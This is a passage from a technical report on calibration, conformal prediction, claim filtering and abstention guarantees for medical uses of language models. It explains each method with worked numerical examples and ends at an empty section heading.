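Some current models tend to report high confidence in their diagnoses. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), six models played the part of a clinician and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. They gave the leading diagnosis a 4 or 5 in at least 95.9 percent of conversations. These ratings were barely related to the probability the models assigned to the diagnosis internally. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports similar results for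 photographs of skin conditions. On a five-point scale, all three models had an average confidence between 4.1 and 4.2 in their first diagnosis, whether or not dermatologists found the case difficult. The correlation between the model's confidence and the dermatologists' was 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Gemini 3 Flash gave its top rating, it agreed with the dermatologists 67 percent of the time.

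Stated confidence is better calibrated on exam questions with a scale from 0 to 100. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average calibration error at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063, while Gemini 2.5 had 0.094 and the older GPT-4o had 0.127. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses general questions, the most accurate of 15 models was also not the best calibrated. On the medical questions, average error varied more by specialty than by model, from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

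Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Confidence Fails* that GPT-5's stated confidence (81 percent) was close to its accuracy (83 percent) on 500 exam questions. For Mistral-7B, a much weaker open model, stated confidence averaged 99 percent and accuracy was 50 percent. The researchers then replaced the correct option on each question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 81 percent of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69 percent, a problem that no confidence threshold can fix.

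The same test shows that a model's stated confidence isn't a readout of its token probabilities. LLaMA-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97 percent, while the token probability of its chosen letter averaged 28 percent. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for GPT-5 because its token probabilities are hidden.

*Jev in Medicine* (September 2026) reports the most recent figures, which are for GPT-6 Sol. The model's average stated probability exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On multiple-choice diagnostic cases, its calibration error was 0.084 and its AUROC was 0.768. Jev, a model that supplies option probabilities directly, had a similar calibration error of 0.105 on these cases but an AUROC of only 0.645. Stated confidence from a current model can therefore be a usable score, and here it separated right from wrong answers better than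 Jev's built-in probabilities did.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) found that models' stated confidence remained far too high on rare diseases, which are harder cases. The AUROC of that confidence ranged from near chance to 0.90, depending on the model.

A high calibration error can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared two models on four blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude Opus 4.7 had a calibration error of 0.25 and Gemini Pro 3 had 0.08, but their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.104 and 0.109. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that was overconfident by 25 points would have a far higher Brier score, so Claude was almost certainly underconfident, meaning it was right more often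 than its stated probabilities implied. A threshold set from graded cases can correct for this kind of error without lengthening the lists.

Measuring how often a model repeats the same answer seems to give somewhat better calibrated confidence than asking the model to state its confidence, but it takes much more computation. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared the confidence that models stated in their first answer with the share of 20 runs that agreed on the most common answer. Using agreement instead of stated confidence lowered the calibration error from 0.208 to 0.168 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.340 to 0.304 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The margins of error overlapped widely, so this is weak evidence on its own. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) also found that repeated sampling gave better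 calibrated confidence, in small open models that answered questions about medical images. Rewording the prompt mostly failed to improve calibration.

### Reading the model's internal layers

With an open-weight model, a hospital can also build a score from the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and software can read off provisional token probabilities after each one. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, use these to measure how much the question contributes to an answer:

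information at layer ℓ = Hℓ(answer without the question) − Hℓ(answer with the question)

Here Hℓ is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that layer ℓ gives to the answer's tokens, so a high value means the answer is improbable. The difference is large if the answer becomes much more probable when the model is given the question. Wang and colleagues add up the differences over all layers and rescale the totals from 0 to 1 among the samples for one question. They then average each answer's rescaled total with its frequency.

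This method needs the same 20 samples as counting, plus further runs without the question, and the hospital needs hardware on which it can run the model itself. The layer readings can separate some options that appear equally often in the samples. But the rescaling compares samples only within one question, so when each sample is a single letter, all questions on which the 20 samples agree still get the same score.

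The gain on medical questions was modest. With an allowed error of 30 percent, lists from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.63 options, compared with 1.84 for a score based on the entropy of the model's output and 1.70 for the strongest earlier method. The lists missed the correct answer 22.6 percent of the time, well below the allowed 30 percent. Wang and colleagues say that their score adds nothing to the guarantee and can improve only the ranking of the answers.

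If the hospital can see the model's written reasoning, it can use that to estimate uncertainty with less computation than repeated sampling. Testoni and Calixto measured the length of the reasoning and counted its self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait". In two reasoning models, a simple regression on these three measures did almost as well as repeated sampling, with only one run per question. It produces one number per case, not one per option, so it is better suited to deciding which cases need a doctor than to building lists of possible answers.

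### Is a guarantee that accepts any score empty?

Random noise can achieve 90 percent coverage, so we can't learn anything about a model from that figure alone. A company that advertises its medical chatbot with "90 percent coverage" and gives no other number hasn't shown that the chatbot knows any medicine.

The usual reply is that the length of the lists exposes a poor score. On Arabic questions, for example, Jais had coverage on target and a low calibration error after scaling. Only the length of its lists showed that the model was contributing almost nothing, since they included 89 percent of the options, compared with 90 percent for a random selection. The guarantee rules out short lists that are wrong too often on average. A poor score has to lead to either long lists or coverage below the target, and anyone with graded cases can check both.

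I think this reply succeeds for a hospital that sees thousands of lists, but it is much weaker for a patient who sees one.

With random scores and a 90 percent target, about 4 lists in 1,000 contain just one of the four options, and that option is right a quarter of the time. A reader can't tell such a list from a one-option list produced with an excellent score. Overconfident models produce short lists far more often. Qwen's raw probabilities gave one-option lists on 30 percent of the English questions, and these lists were right less than 90 percent of the time.

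List lengths can be compared fairly only on the same cases. Even a weak score can give short lists on an easy exam, so a hospital choosing between two scores has to try both on graded questions from its own patients.

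## Guarantees for free-text answers

In a multiple-choice question, software can score every option, so the correct one always has a chance of entering the prediction set. Most medical questions come without options. A question like "Why does my knee swell after I run?" has more possible answers than any computer could score, many of them the same answer in different words. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues pointed out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) that a threshold still defines a set of answers for such questions, but nobody can list that set or describe it in a usable way.

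Questions with free-text answers rarely have a single correct answer. Two reports on the same X-ray can both be right without sharing a sentence, so a grader has to decide whether each one is acceptable. Coverage is then the share of cases in which the set contains at least one acceptable answer.

There are still two main ways to get a guarantee. One is to sample several complete answers and use graded cases to decide which to show. The other, claim filtering, splits a single answer into claims and deletes those with the lowest scores.

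### Sampling until a good answer is likely

The best-known sampling method comes from *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023). The model writes candidate answers one at a time, and software adds each one to a set unless it is too similar to an answer already there or its quality score is too low. The software then computes a confidence score for the whole set. Sampling stops when this score is high enough or when the model has written the maximum number of candidates, which was 20 in the experiments.

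The method has three cut-offs, for similarity, quality and stopping. Quach and colleagues calculated the quality score from the model's token probabilities, adjusted for text length. They tried three measures of confidence in the set: the number of samples so far, the best quality score in the set, and the sum of the quality scores. Counting samples works with a black-box model, but the other two measures need token probabilities.

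If every sample had the same known chance p of being acceptable, independently of the others, no calibration would be necessary. The number of samples needed for an error rate of ε would be

k = ⌈log ε ÷ log(1 − p)⌉

If each sampled answer independently has a probability p = 0.3 of being acceptable, seven samples are enough to keep the chance of getting no acceptable answer below ε = 0.1. In practice, p is unknown and varies from case to case. A model might describe a normal chest X-ray acceptably nine times in ten and a rare lung disease almost never, so the hospital has to set the cut-offs from graded cases.

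### Learn-then-test calibration

The basic conformal method sorts the graded scores and picks one as the threshold. This doesn't work with three cut-offs, because their combinations have no single order. Quach and colleagues instead used learn-then-test, a procedure published in 2021 that treats each combination as a hypothesis to test.

Suppose a hospital has 200 graded X-rays and allows an error rate of 30 percent. It runs the sampling routine on all 200 with one combination of cut-offs, and 45 of the sets contain no acceptable report. The hospital then works out how likely so few misses would be if the true error rate were 30 percent:

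p-value = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ number of misses)

If the true error rate were 30 percent, the hospital would expect 60 misses, and the chance of 45 or fewer would be only about 1 percent. The combination therefore passes a test at the 5 percent level. A combination with 52 misses would fail, even though its observed error rate is only 26 percent, because a true rate of 30 percent would produce 52 or fewer misses about 12 percent of the time.

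Testing many combinations also raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Ten values for each cut-off give 1,000 combinations, and if all of them were bad, about 50 could pass. Quach and colleagues used some of the graded cases to rank the combinations from most to least promising. They then tested them in that order on other graded cases and stopped at the first failure. A bad combination can pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. Among the combinations that passed, they chose the one with the best balance of short sets and few wasted samples.

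The resulting guarantee has two levels:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer, given the calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the level of the test, 5 percent in this example. The hospital has at least a 95 percent chance of drawing a calibration set that produces cut-offs with at least 70 percent coverage. The basic method guarantees the target coverage only on average over calibration sets. The stronger guarantee requires a safety margin, which is why 52 misses in 200 were too many.

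The proof also assumes that cases are drawn independently from the same population, a stricter condition than exchangeability. Quach and colleagues note that this excludes conversations in which each prompt depends on earlier ones, so a hospital couldn't treat successive turns of a patient's chat as separate cases.

### Chest X-ray reports

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, one of them medical. For the medical task, they trained a small model, built from an image encoder and the smallest version of GPT-2, to write reports on chest X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. They graded the reports with CheXbert, a program that labels a report for 14 conditions. A report was acceptable if all 14 labels matched those of the radiologist's report.

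Across 100 random splits of about 15,700 cases, the average error rate never exceeded the allowed rate. Taking a fixed number of samples gave sets of competitive length, but stopping as soon as one report had a high enough quality score wasted far fewer samples.

One of the published examples shows how much depends on the grader. The radiologist had described probable scarring at the top of both lungs and at the base of the left. The model's third report mentioned scarring only at the top of the right lung, but it counted as acceptable because CheXbert's labels don't distinguish left from right. In another example, sampling stopped after five reports, none of them acceptable. The target Quach and colleagues used there allows such failures in up to 30 percent of cases.

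A much larger and newer model did not make the sets short. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) used MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, to write ten reports for each of 293 patients from the same collection. Two radiologists compared the reports for 97 of the patients with the images and judged 39.4 percent of those reports acceptable, meaning that no clinically relevant finding was wrong or missing.

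The researchers calibrated conformal language modeling on the other 196 patients, using a looser form of the CheXbert comparison because exact matches were too rare. At a 70 percent target, the sets contained an average of 9.6 to 9.9 of the ten reports, and coverage as judged by the radiologists was 75 to 76 percent. A later method, SCOPE-Gen, produced smaller sets of 4.7 to 5.0 reports, but its coverage was 67 to 68 percent, just under the target. No theorem guaranteed either result, because the calibration used CheXbert scores and the test used the radiologists' verdicts. Across patients, the correlation between the two was −0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

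At a 55 percent target, one version of conformal language modeling returned all ten reports for every patient, but coverage was only 77 percent. For the remaining 23 percent of patients, none of the ten reports was acceptable. If each report had an independent 39.4 percent chance of being acceptable, all ten would be unacceptable for fewer than 1 percent of patients. Repeated reports on the same X-ray must therefore tend to be wrong together, and no cut-off could give a hospital 90 percent coverage from these ten reports.

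Kontogeorgis and colleagues also tried calibrating on the radiologists' judgments, using 77 patients in each random split. At the 70 percent target, conformal language modeling found usable cut-offs in at most 6 of 100 splits. The safety margin is probably one reason. If the best possible error rate is about 23 percent, the hospital can expect about 18 misses in 77 cases even when it shows every report. A true error rate of 30 percent would produce 18 or fewer misses about one time in eight, so the test can't rule it out.

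### Black-box sampling and its hidden condition

In *ConU*, a method for black-box models, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) again used a single threshold. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. An answer's score is low if its group is large and its meaning is close to that of other common answers. For each graded question, they recorded the score of the correct sample closest to the reference answer. They then sorted these scores and picked the threshold as in the basic method.

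The researchers asked seven models questions from two collections of medical exam questions, without giving answer options. With an allowed error of 10 percent, coverage was at least 90 percent for every model on both collections. GPT-3.5-turbo's sets averaged 2.5 answers on one collection and 2.0 on the other. The sets from LLaMA-2-7B, a weaker model, averaged 4.3 and 3.1.

These numbers look better than they are. The proof assumes that at least one of the ten samples is correct, and the reported coverage almost certainly leaves out the questions where none was. LLaMA-2-7B's coverage on the first collection was 100 percent, although its most likely answer was right on only 38 percent of the questions. Ten samples from such a model are very unlikely to have included a correct answer to every question.

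The guarantee assumes that the sampled answers include a correct one. If they do for 80 percent of questions, and the sets then keep it 90 percent of the time, overall coverage is 72 percent. A hospital can measure the 80 percent on graded questions, but it can't tell whether the samples for a new patient's question include a correct answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real applications need a way to check this.

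Automatic grading adds to the uncertainty. An answer counted as correct if a small language model rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or more. "Type 1 diabetes" could easily pass when the reference answer is "type 2 diabetes".

### When no sample is correct

Unlike cause-of-death codes, free-text answers have no official list that software could use to add an answer missing from the samples. If all the samples are wrong, every answer that passes the threshold will be wrong too.

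Noorani and colleagues deal with this by adding an artificial answer, "Everything Else", for every answer the model has not produced. A set might contain pneumonia, tuberculosis and "Everything Else". Such a set always counts as covering the correct answer, but a doctor learns little from it. Their method is therefore designed to include "Everything Else" as rarely as possible while still meeting the target.

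How often sets need the label depends on the model. Suppose the samples include a correct answer in 70 percent of cases and the target is 90 percent. The label must then cover the missing 20 percentage points, so at least one set in five has to include it. The real share will be higher, because the software can't identify exactly which cases have only wrong samples and will add the label to some that don't need it. According to Noorani and colleagues, earlier sampling methods, including conformal language modeling, can't provide valid sets when the target is higher than the share of cases in which a few samples include a correct answer.

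The method decides when to add the label by estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that the correct answer is not among the samples. A classic estimate, due to Good and Turing, is the share of samples whose answer appears exactly once. If 17 of 20 samples are gout and 3 are pseudogout, the estimate is zero. If 11 of the 20 are diagnoses that appear only once, the estimate is 55 percent, and more sampling would probably produce new diagnoses.

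The same idea can save queries. The first few extra samples usually reduce the missing mass more than later ones. Noorani and colleagues show that, when the number of queries is limited, one should keep sampling a question only while another sample would reduce the missing mass by more than a fixed amount. Easy questions then get few samples, which leaves more for questions where further sampling helps.

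The missing-mass estimate measures how much of the model's own range of answers remains unseen, so a model that names the same wrong disease 20 times has an estimated missing mass of zero. The derivation of the ideal rule assumes that the model draws its answers with the true probabilities, which no real model does. Coverage doesn't depend on this assumption, because the final threshold comes from graded cases. But if a model often repeats the same error, the threshold must loosen until "Everything Else" appears in sets where the samples all agree.

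Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, take a simpler approach and tell the user which targets are out of reach. They count the graded questions for which every sample is wrong and compute a minimum risk level:

α_min = (questions with no acceptable sample) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose the hospital samples 20 answers to each of its 99 graded questions, and for 12 questions all 20 are wrong. The minimum is 12 percent, so a 90 percent target is impossible with this model and this number of samples. For a feasible target, the method chooses the strictest threshold for which

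(number of misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

This rule is slightly stricter than the paper's stated minimum. Even if the hospital keeps every sample, it has 12 misses, so the rule gives 13 ÷ 100, or 13 percent. An allowed error of 12 percent would meet the paper's minimum but leave the hospital without a valid threshold. With thousands of graded questions, the difference is negligible.

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, as in the basic method, although Li and colleagues describe their procedure as learn-then-test. They tested it on six question collections, two of them medical, with five open models of between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Coverage usually missed the target when the allowed error was below the minimum, and stayed close to the target or exceeded it when the allowed error was above the minimum. Taking more samples lowered the minimum, but each increase helped less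 than the one before. Changing the score affected the length of the sets much more than their coverage.

The method still applies one threshold to all questions. In simulations reported in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026), a single threshold covered hard questions too rarely and easy ones too often.

### Deleting claims from a single answer

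A set of sampled answers can be useful when each answer is a diagnosis of one or two words, but it is much less useful when each is several paragraphs of advice. A patient who receives five versions, at least one of which is probably acceptable, still has to work out which one to follow.

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) keep a single answer and make it less specific until it is likely to be correct. A vague statement can be true in more ways than a precise one, so deleting details raises the chance of being correct, just as adding options to a prediction set does. The method works with black-box models.

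First, software, usually another language model, splits each answer into claims. Each claim then gets a score. A higher score means the claim is more trusted, the reverse of the basic method. One common score is the share of other sampled answers to the same question that support the claim. Finally, graders mark every claim in the calibration answers as true or false.

Suppose one of the hospital's calibration answers is about ibuprofen:

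| Claim | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen reduces pain and inflammation | 0.95 | true |
| Taking it with food may reduce stomach upset | 0.80 | true |
| It is safe throughout pregnancy | 0.60 | false |
| People with kidney disease should ask a doctor first | 0.40 | true |

If the hospital keeps only claims that score above 0.60, every remaining claim is true. With any lower cut-off, the false claim about pregnancy stays in. The lowest safe cut-off for this answer is therefore 0.60, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. For an answer with no false claims, the lowest safe cut-off is below every score, because no claim needs to be removed.

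The hospital finds the lowest safe cut-off for each of its 99 calibration answers. For a 90 percent target, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these cut-offs. If the threshold is 0.85, the hospital keeps only the claims in a new answer that score above 0.85. In the ibuprofen answer, it would keep only the first claim.

The proof is the same as for multiple-choice questions, except that the lowest safe cut-off replaces the correct option's score. At least 90 percent of the time, the new answer's lowest safe cut-off is no higher than the threshold, so the threshold removes every false claim.

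### What the promise leaves out

The guarantee for a filtered answer is

P(at least one retained claim is false) ≤ α

The probability applies to whole answers, not individual claims. With α at 0.1, at least nine in ten filtered answers should contain no false claims. Any others may contain one false claim or consist entirely of them. The guarantee also treats all false claims alike, so a wrong drug approval date counts as much as a wrong dose.

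A filter that deletes every claim always satisfies the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no false claims.

The guarantee doesn't count omissions as errors either. In the ibuprofen example, the filter removes the warning about kidney disease along with the false claim about pregnancy. The remaining sentence is true, but a patient with kidney disease would no longer see the warning. Filtering can also separate advice from its exceptions. For example, it might keep "Take two tablets every six hours" but remove "unless you weigh less than 40 kilograms." Graders who judge each claim on its own would not count this as an error.

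Mohri and Hashimoto reported guarantees of 80 to 90 percent while keeping most of the original text. They tested the method on biographies, general knowledge and mathematics. Results for medical answers were less encouraging.

### How much medical text survives

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to questions from MedLFQA, a benchmark that combines five collections of health questions. They repeated the experiment over 100 random splits, each with 2,354 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. With a 90 percent target and Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency-based score, the filter kept an average of only 24 percent of the claims.

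A better score raised the share of claims kept to 39 percent, though the filter still removed about six in ten. Using a technique they call conditional boosting, the researchers combined four scores and chose the weights that kept the most claims after calibration. The guarantee is the same with either score, so the entire gain comes from better separating true claims from false ones.

One question was how often a person needs the shingles vaccine. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered that doctors typically recommend it once in a lifetime for adults aged 50 and older, in two doses given two to six months apart, and advised the reader to consult a healthcare provider. At the 90 percent level, the standard filter deleted almost the whole answer. When Cherian and colleagues lowered the level to 63 percent and used the boosted score, almost all of it remained. Because the score also changed, the comparison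 slightly exaggerates the effect of the level.

The 63 percent came from a method called level-adaptive conformal prediction. The hospital decides how much text to keep, instead of fixing the error rate and accepting whatever text remains, and the method then calculates the level it can guarantee. In the MedLFQA experiment, the researchers aimed to keep at least 70 percent of the claims in each answer and succeeded for most answers. The guaranteed levels ranged from 50 to 85 percent.

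The standard proof covers only a level chosen in advance, not one adjusted after seeing the answer, so a hospital can't get the same result by running the standard filter and lowering the level whenever it removes too much text. Cherian and colleagues instead fit a cut-off that depends on features of the question and answer, including the promised level. Under their guarantee, among answers with a promised level between 70 and 80 percent, for example, between 70 and 80 percent are free of false claims. In the tests, the promised and actual rates agreed closely.

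A 63 percent guarantee means there may be a 37 percent chance that the answer contains at least one false claim. That is a poor standard for medical advice, but the original answer carried at least as much risk and gave no indication of it. The stated level could help a hospital pick out the riskier answers for a nurse to check before patients see them, though it doesn't show which claim is likely to be wrong.

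The share of text the filter keeps depends heavily on the model, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date. If at least 90 of the hospital's 99 calibration answers contained no false claims, the model would already meet the target without filtering. The 90th smallest safe cut-off would then be below every score, and the filter would delete nothing. At a 99 percent target, the same model could lose a lot of text, because the threshold would depend on the few false claims with the highest scores.

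### Measuring empty answers

Experiments on claim filtering usually report empirical factuality, the share of filtered answers with no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, criticize this measure because it counts empty answers as successes. They propose also reporting the non-empty rate, which is the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and non-vacuous empirical factuality, which is the share of these non-empty answers with no false claims.

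Suppose a filter with a 90 percent target processes 100 answers. It deletes everything in 60 of them, and 10 of the other 40 still contain a false claim. Empirical factuality is 90 percent, exactly on target. But the non-empty rate is 40 percent, and non-vacuous factuality is only 75 percent. A patient who actually receives some text therefore has a one in four chance of reading a false claim. In general,

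non-vacuous factuality = 1 − (1 − empirical factuality) ÷ non-empty rate

The filter would still meet its target if only 10 percent of answers were non-empty and every non-empty answer contained a false claim.

An answer can be non-empty and free of false claims but still useless, as a reply to the shingles question would be if it kept only "consult a healthcare provider." Chen and colleagues therefore also measure sufficient correctness, the share of answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question. A low value can mean that the model left something out or that the filter deleted it. To separate these causes, they also compute it for just the answers that were sufficient before filtering.

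Researchers tested claim filtering on biographies, mathematics problems and questions from web searches, but not on medical material. They used open models from several families and gave them reference texts. When they demanded high factuality, the filtered answers were often empty or otherwise unhelpful. The guarantee also failed when the calibration questions differed from the test questions. Nothing in the method suggests that medical answers would avoid these problems, but how many would end up empty depends on the model and the score.

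### Cut-offs that adapt to the question

A single threshold for all questions can also delete too much on some topics and too little on others. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, using eight non-medical topics with about 300 answers each. The target was for 80 percent of filtered answers to be free of false claims. Mistral 7B's answers came close to that on average over all topics, but the share was 86 percent for inventions and 73 percent for landmarks.

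The method uses a small neural network to predict, from a question's wording, how strict the cut-off for that question should be. It rescales the claims' scores by this prediction, then uses a separate batch of graded answers to set one threshold for the rescaled scores. Because the network was not trained on that batch, the overall guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions bring the results for individual topics closer to the target.

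The adaptive cut-offs reduced the average gap between a topic's coverage and the target from 3.60 to 0.87 percentage points for Mistral 7B, and from 6.45 to 0.85 for Gemma-3 12B. However, they saved almost no additional text. With Mistral 7B, the filter removed 82.0 percent of the correct claims, compared with 82.2 percent before. It now deleted less from answers about inventions and more from answers about landmarks. In a hospital, this would help stop one group of patients from getting less reliable answers than another, but the answers would contain as little information as before.

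Keeping more correct claims requires a better scoring method or a model that makes fewer false claims. Chen and colleagues found that small programs trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. These programs compare each claim with a reference text, which in the tests was always supposed to contain the information needed to answer the question. A hospital would first have to find the right guideline for each patient's question, and if it found the wrong one, the program could give a true claim a low score.

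## Releasing some outputs and sending the rest to a person

A hospital can also leave the model's output as it is and decide only whether to use it. Software releases the output if it seems reliable enough. Otherwise, it passes the case to a person, which researchers call abstention. The guarantees for such systems limit errors among the released outputs but don't cover the withheld cases, which staff answer.

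### Three error rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a language model reads 1,000 clinic notes and extracts each patient's dose of a blood thinner. The system releases 600 doses and sends the other 400 notes to a nurse. Of the released doses, 30 are wrong. Errors therefore make up 3 percent of all notes but 5 percent of released doses. In general,

error rate among released cases = errors as a share of all cases ÷ share released

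A doctor who sees a released dose needs the 5 percent figure, which is the error rate among released doses. The gap between this figure and the 3 percent error rate across all notes grows as the system withholds more doses. If it released only 60 doses and 30 were wrong, errors would still be 3 percent of all notes, but half the released doses would be wrong.

A hospital may also want to limit the probability that the error rate exceeds some level. If the 1,000 notes are its graded cases, the observed error rate among released doses is exactly 5 percent, but the true rate could be higher. The standard exact calculation for proportions gives an upper limit of about 6.7 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the hospital can't promise with that confidence that at most 5 percent of future released doses will be wrong.

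These figures don't include the nurse's mistakes. If the nurse gets 20 of the 400 withheld doses wrong, the hospital's records contain 50 wrong doses, and a guarantee about the model doesn't limit the nurse's 20.

### Conformal abstention

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that limits errors as a share of all cases. The system samples several answers to a question, counts how many agree with the one it would release, and withholds that answer if the count is below a threshold.

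To set the threshold, they use graded questions and choose the lowest one for which

(wrong answers released + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 graded questions and an allowed error of 10 percent, at most nine of the released answers may be wrong. The "+ 1" counts the new question as if the system had released a wrong answer to it. The proof also requires that the number of wrong released answers never rise as the threshold gets stricter, which holds because a stricter threshold can only remove answers from the released set.

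The researchers tested the method on Gemini Pro, a model from 2023, with 4,000 non-medical puzzles about people's schedules. With an allowed error of 10 percent and 3,200 graded questions, one version withheld 11.7 percent of answers. It released wrong answers to 8.2 percent of all questions, so 9.3 percent of the released answers were wrong. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers' check of their automatic grader allowed it to understate errors by up to 5 percentage points.

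The graded questions account for mistakes that the model repeats in every sample, but the system will still release these mistakes, even with a stricter threshold.

### Giving dangerous errors more weight

The rule for conformal abstention counts a tenfold overdose and a misspelt drug name as one error each. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a more general rule that lets a hospital assign each error its own cost, or loss. It chooses the least cautious threshold for which

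(total loss on the graded cases + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss in a single case, and α now limits the average loss per case. If every error has a loss of 1, this is the same as the abstention rule.

Suppose the hospital gives a dangerous dosing error a loss of 10 and a trivial error a loss of 1, and wants an average loss of at most 0.1. With 999 graded notes, the total loss among released outputs can be at most 90. That allows nine dangerous errors, 90 trivial ones, or a mix such as five dangerous and 40 trivial. The limit on the average loss also means that dangerous errors can occur in at most 1 percent of all future notes.

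Heavier weights require more graded cases. With 99 graded notes, the rule allows no errors, because B alone uses up the limit. With fewer than 99, the system must withhold everything. If every error had a loss of 1, nine graded notes would be enough for the system to release something.

The loss can also measure how much the model missed. In one experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an image model marked polyps in pictures of the gut, and the loss was the share of each polyp's area that it failed to mark. With 1,000 graded images and a limit of 10 percent, the average share missed was 9.87 percent over 1,000 random splits. This is an average over images, so the model could miss one polyp entirely if it marked others almost completely.

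*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states three conditions for the method. Losses must have an upper limit, a more cautious setting must never increase the loss, and the most cautious setting must always meet the target. Withholding everything meets the last condition only because withheld cases have no loss.

In a hospital, though, withholding an X-ray report may delay treatment. The hospital can't simply add a penalty for delay, because the loss could then rise as the system becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the second condition, the average loss can come close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such losses by requiring the procedure to be stable, which roughly means that adding or removing one graded case has little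 effect on the loss.

### Limiting errors among the released outputs

The error rate among released outputs can also rise when the threshold is stricter. If the system releases ten answers and one is wrong, the rate is 10 percent. A stricter threshold might withhold five of the correct answers and keep the wrong one, which raises the rate to 20 percent. The simple abstention rule therefore doesn't work for this rate.

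Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, deal with this by calculating an upper limit on the true error rate at each candidate threshold. They then choose the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping this limit within the allowed rate. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

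As with learn-then-test, the upper limit has to allow for the number of thresholds tried. For 30 errors in 600 released doses, it rises from 6.7 percent with one threshold to about 8 percent with 20. The theorem includes this correction and requires the hospital to fix the candidate thresholds before it sees the grades. The algorithm printed in the paper omits both the correction and the requirement, so a hospital should follow the theorem.

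Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, choose which outputs to release from a whole batch. They first train a small program on graded outputs to predict whether a new one is acceptable. On a separate calibration set, they then compare each new output with the unacceptable ones:

p-value = (1 + unacceptable calibration outputs rated at least as highly) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose the calibration set has 150 graded X-ray reports, and the program rated five unacceptable ones at least as highly as a new report. The new report's p-value is 6/151, or about 0.04. In a batch of 100 new reports, one would expect at most four to be unacceptable and have a p-value of 0.04 or less. If 40 reports have p-values that low, the hospital can release all 40, because four is 10 percent of 40.

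This procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of released outputs that are unacceptable, averaged over batches. A batch with no released outputs counts as zero. If a hospital released nothing from nine of every ten batches and a single wrong report from the tenth, the rate would be 10 percent even though every released report was wrong. A hospital that releases only a few reports at a time should therefore also check the share of all its released reports that are wrong.

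To test the method, the researchers trained a small model on 43,300 chest X-rays, largely as Quach and colleagues had done, and used it to write ten reports for each new image. The first report was the candidate for release, and the program evaluated it partly by how similar the ten reports were. A report counted as acceptable if at least 12 of its 14 CheXbert labels matched those of the radiologist's report.

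Over 500 repetitions, the average false discovery rate stayed within the target. About 500 graded reports, including those used to train the program, were enough for the method to work well. The researchers plotted the share of acceptable reports the system released, not the share of all reports it withheld. The system released a smaller share of acceptable reports than of acceptable answers in a test on trivia questions, so it sent a larger share of the good reports to people unnecessarily.

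The definition of an acceptable report is a weakness of this experiment. A report that missed a collapsed lung could still pass if its other labels matched. The guarantee limits disagreements with CheXbert's labels, and Kontogeorgis and colleagues found that these can be a poor guide to radiologists' verdicts.

### Extracting facts from medical records

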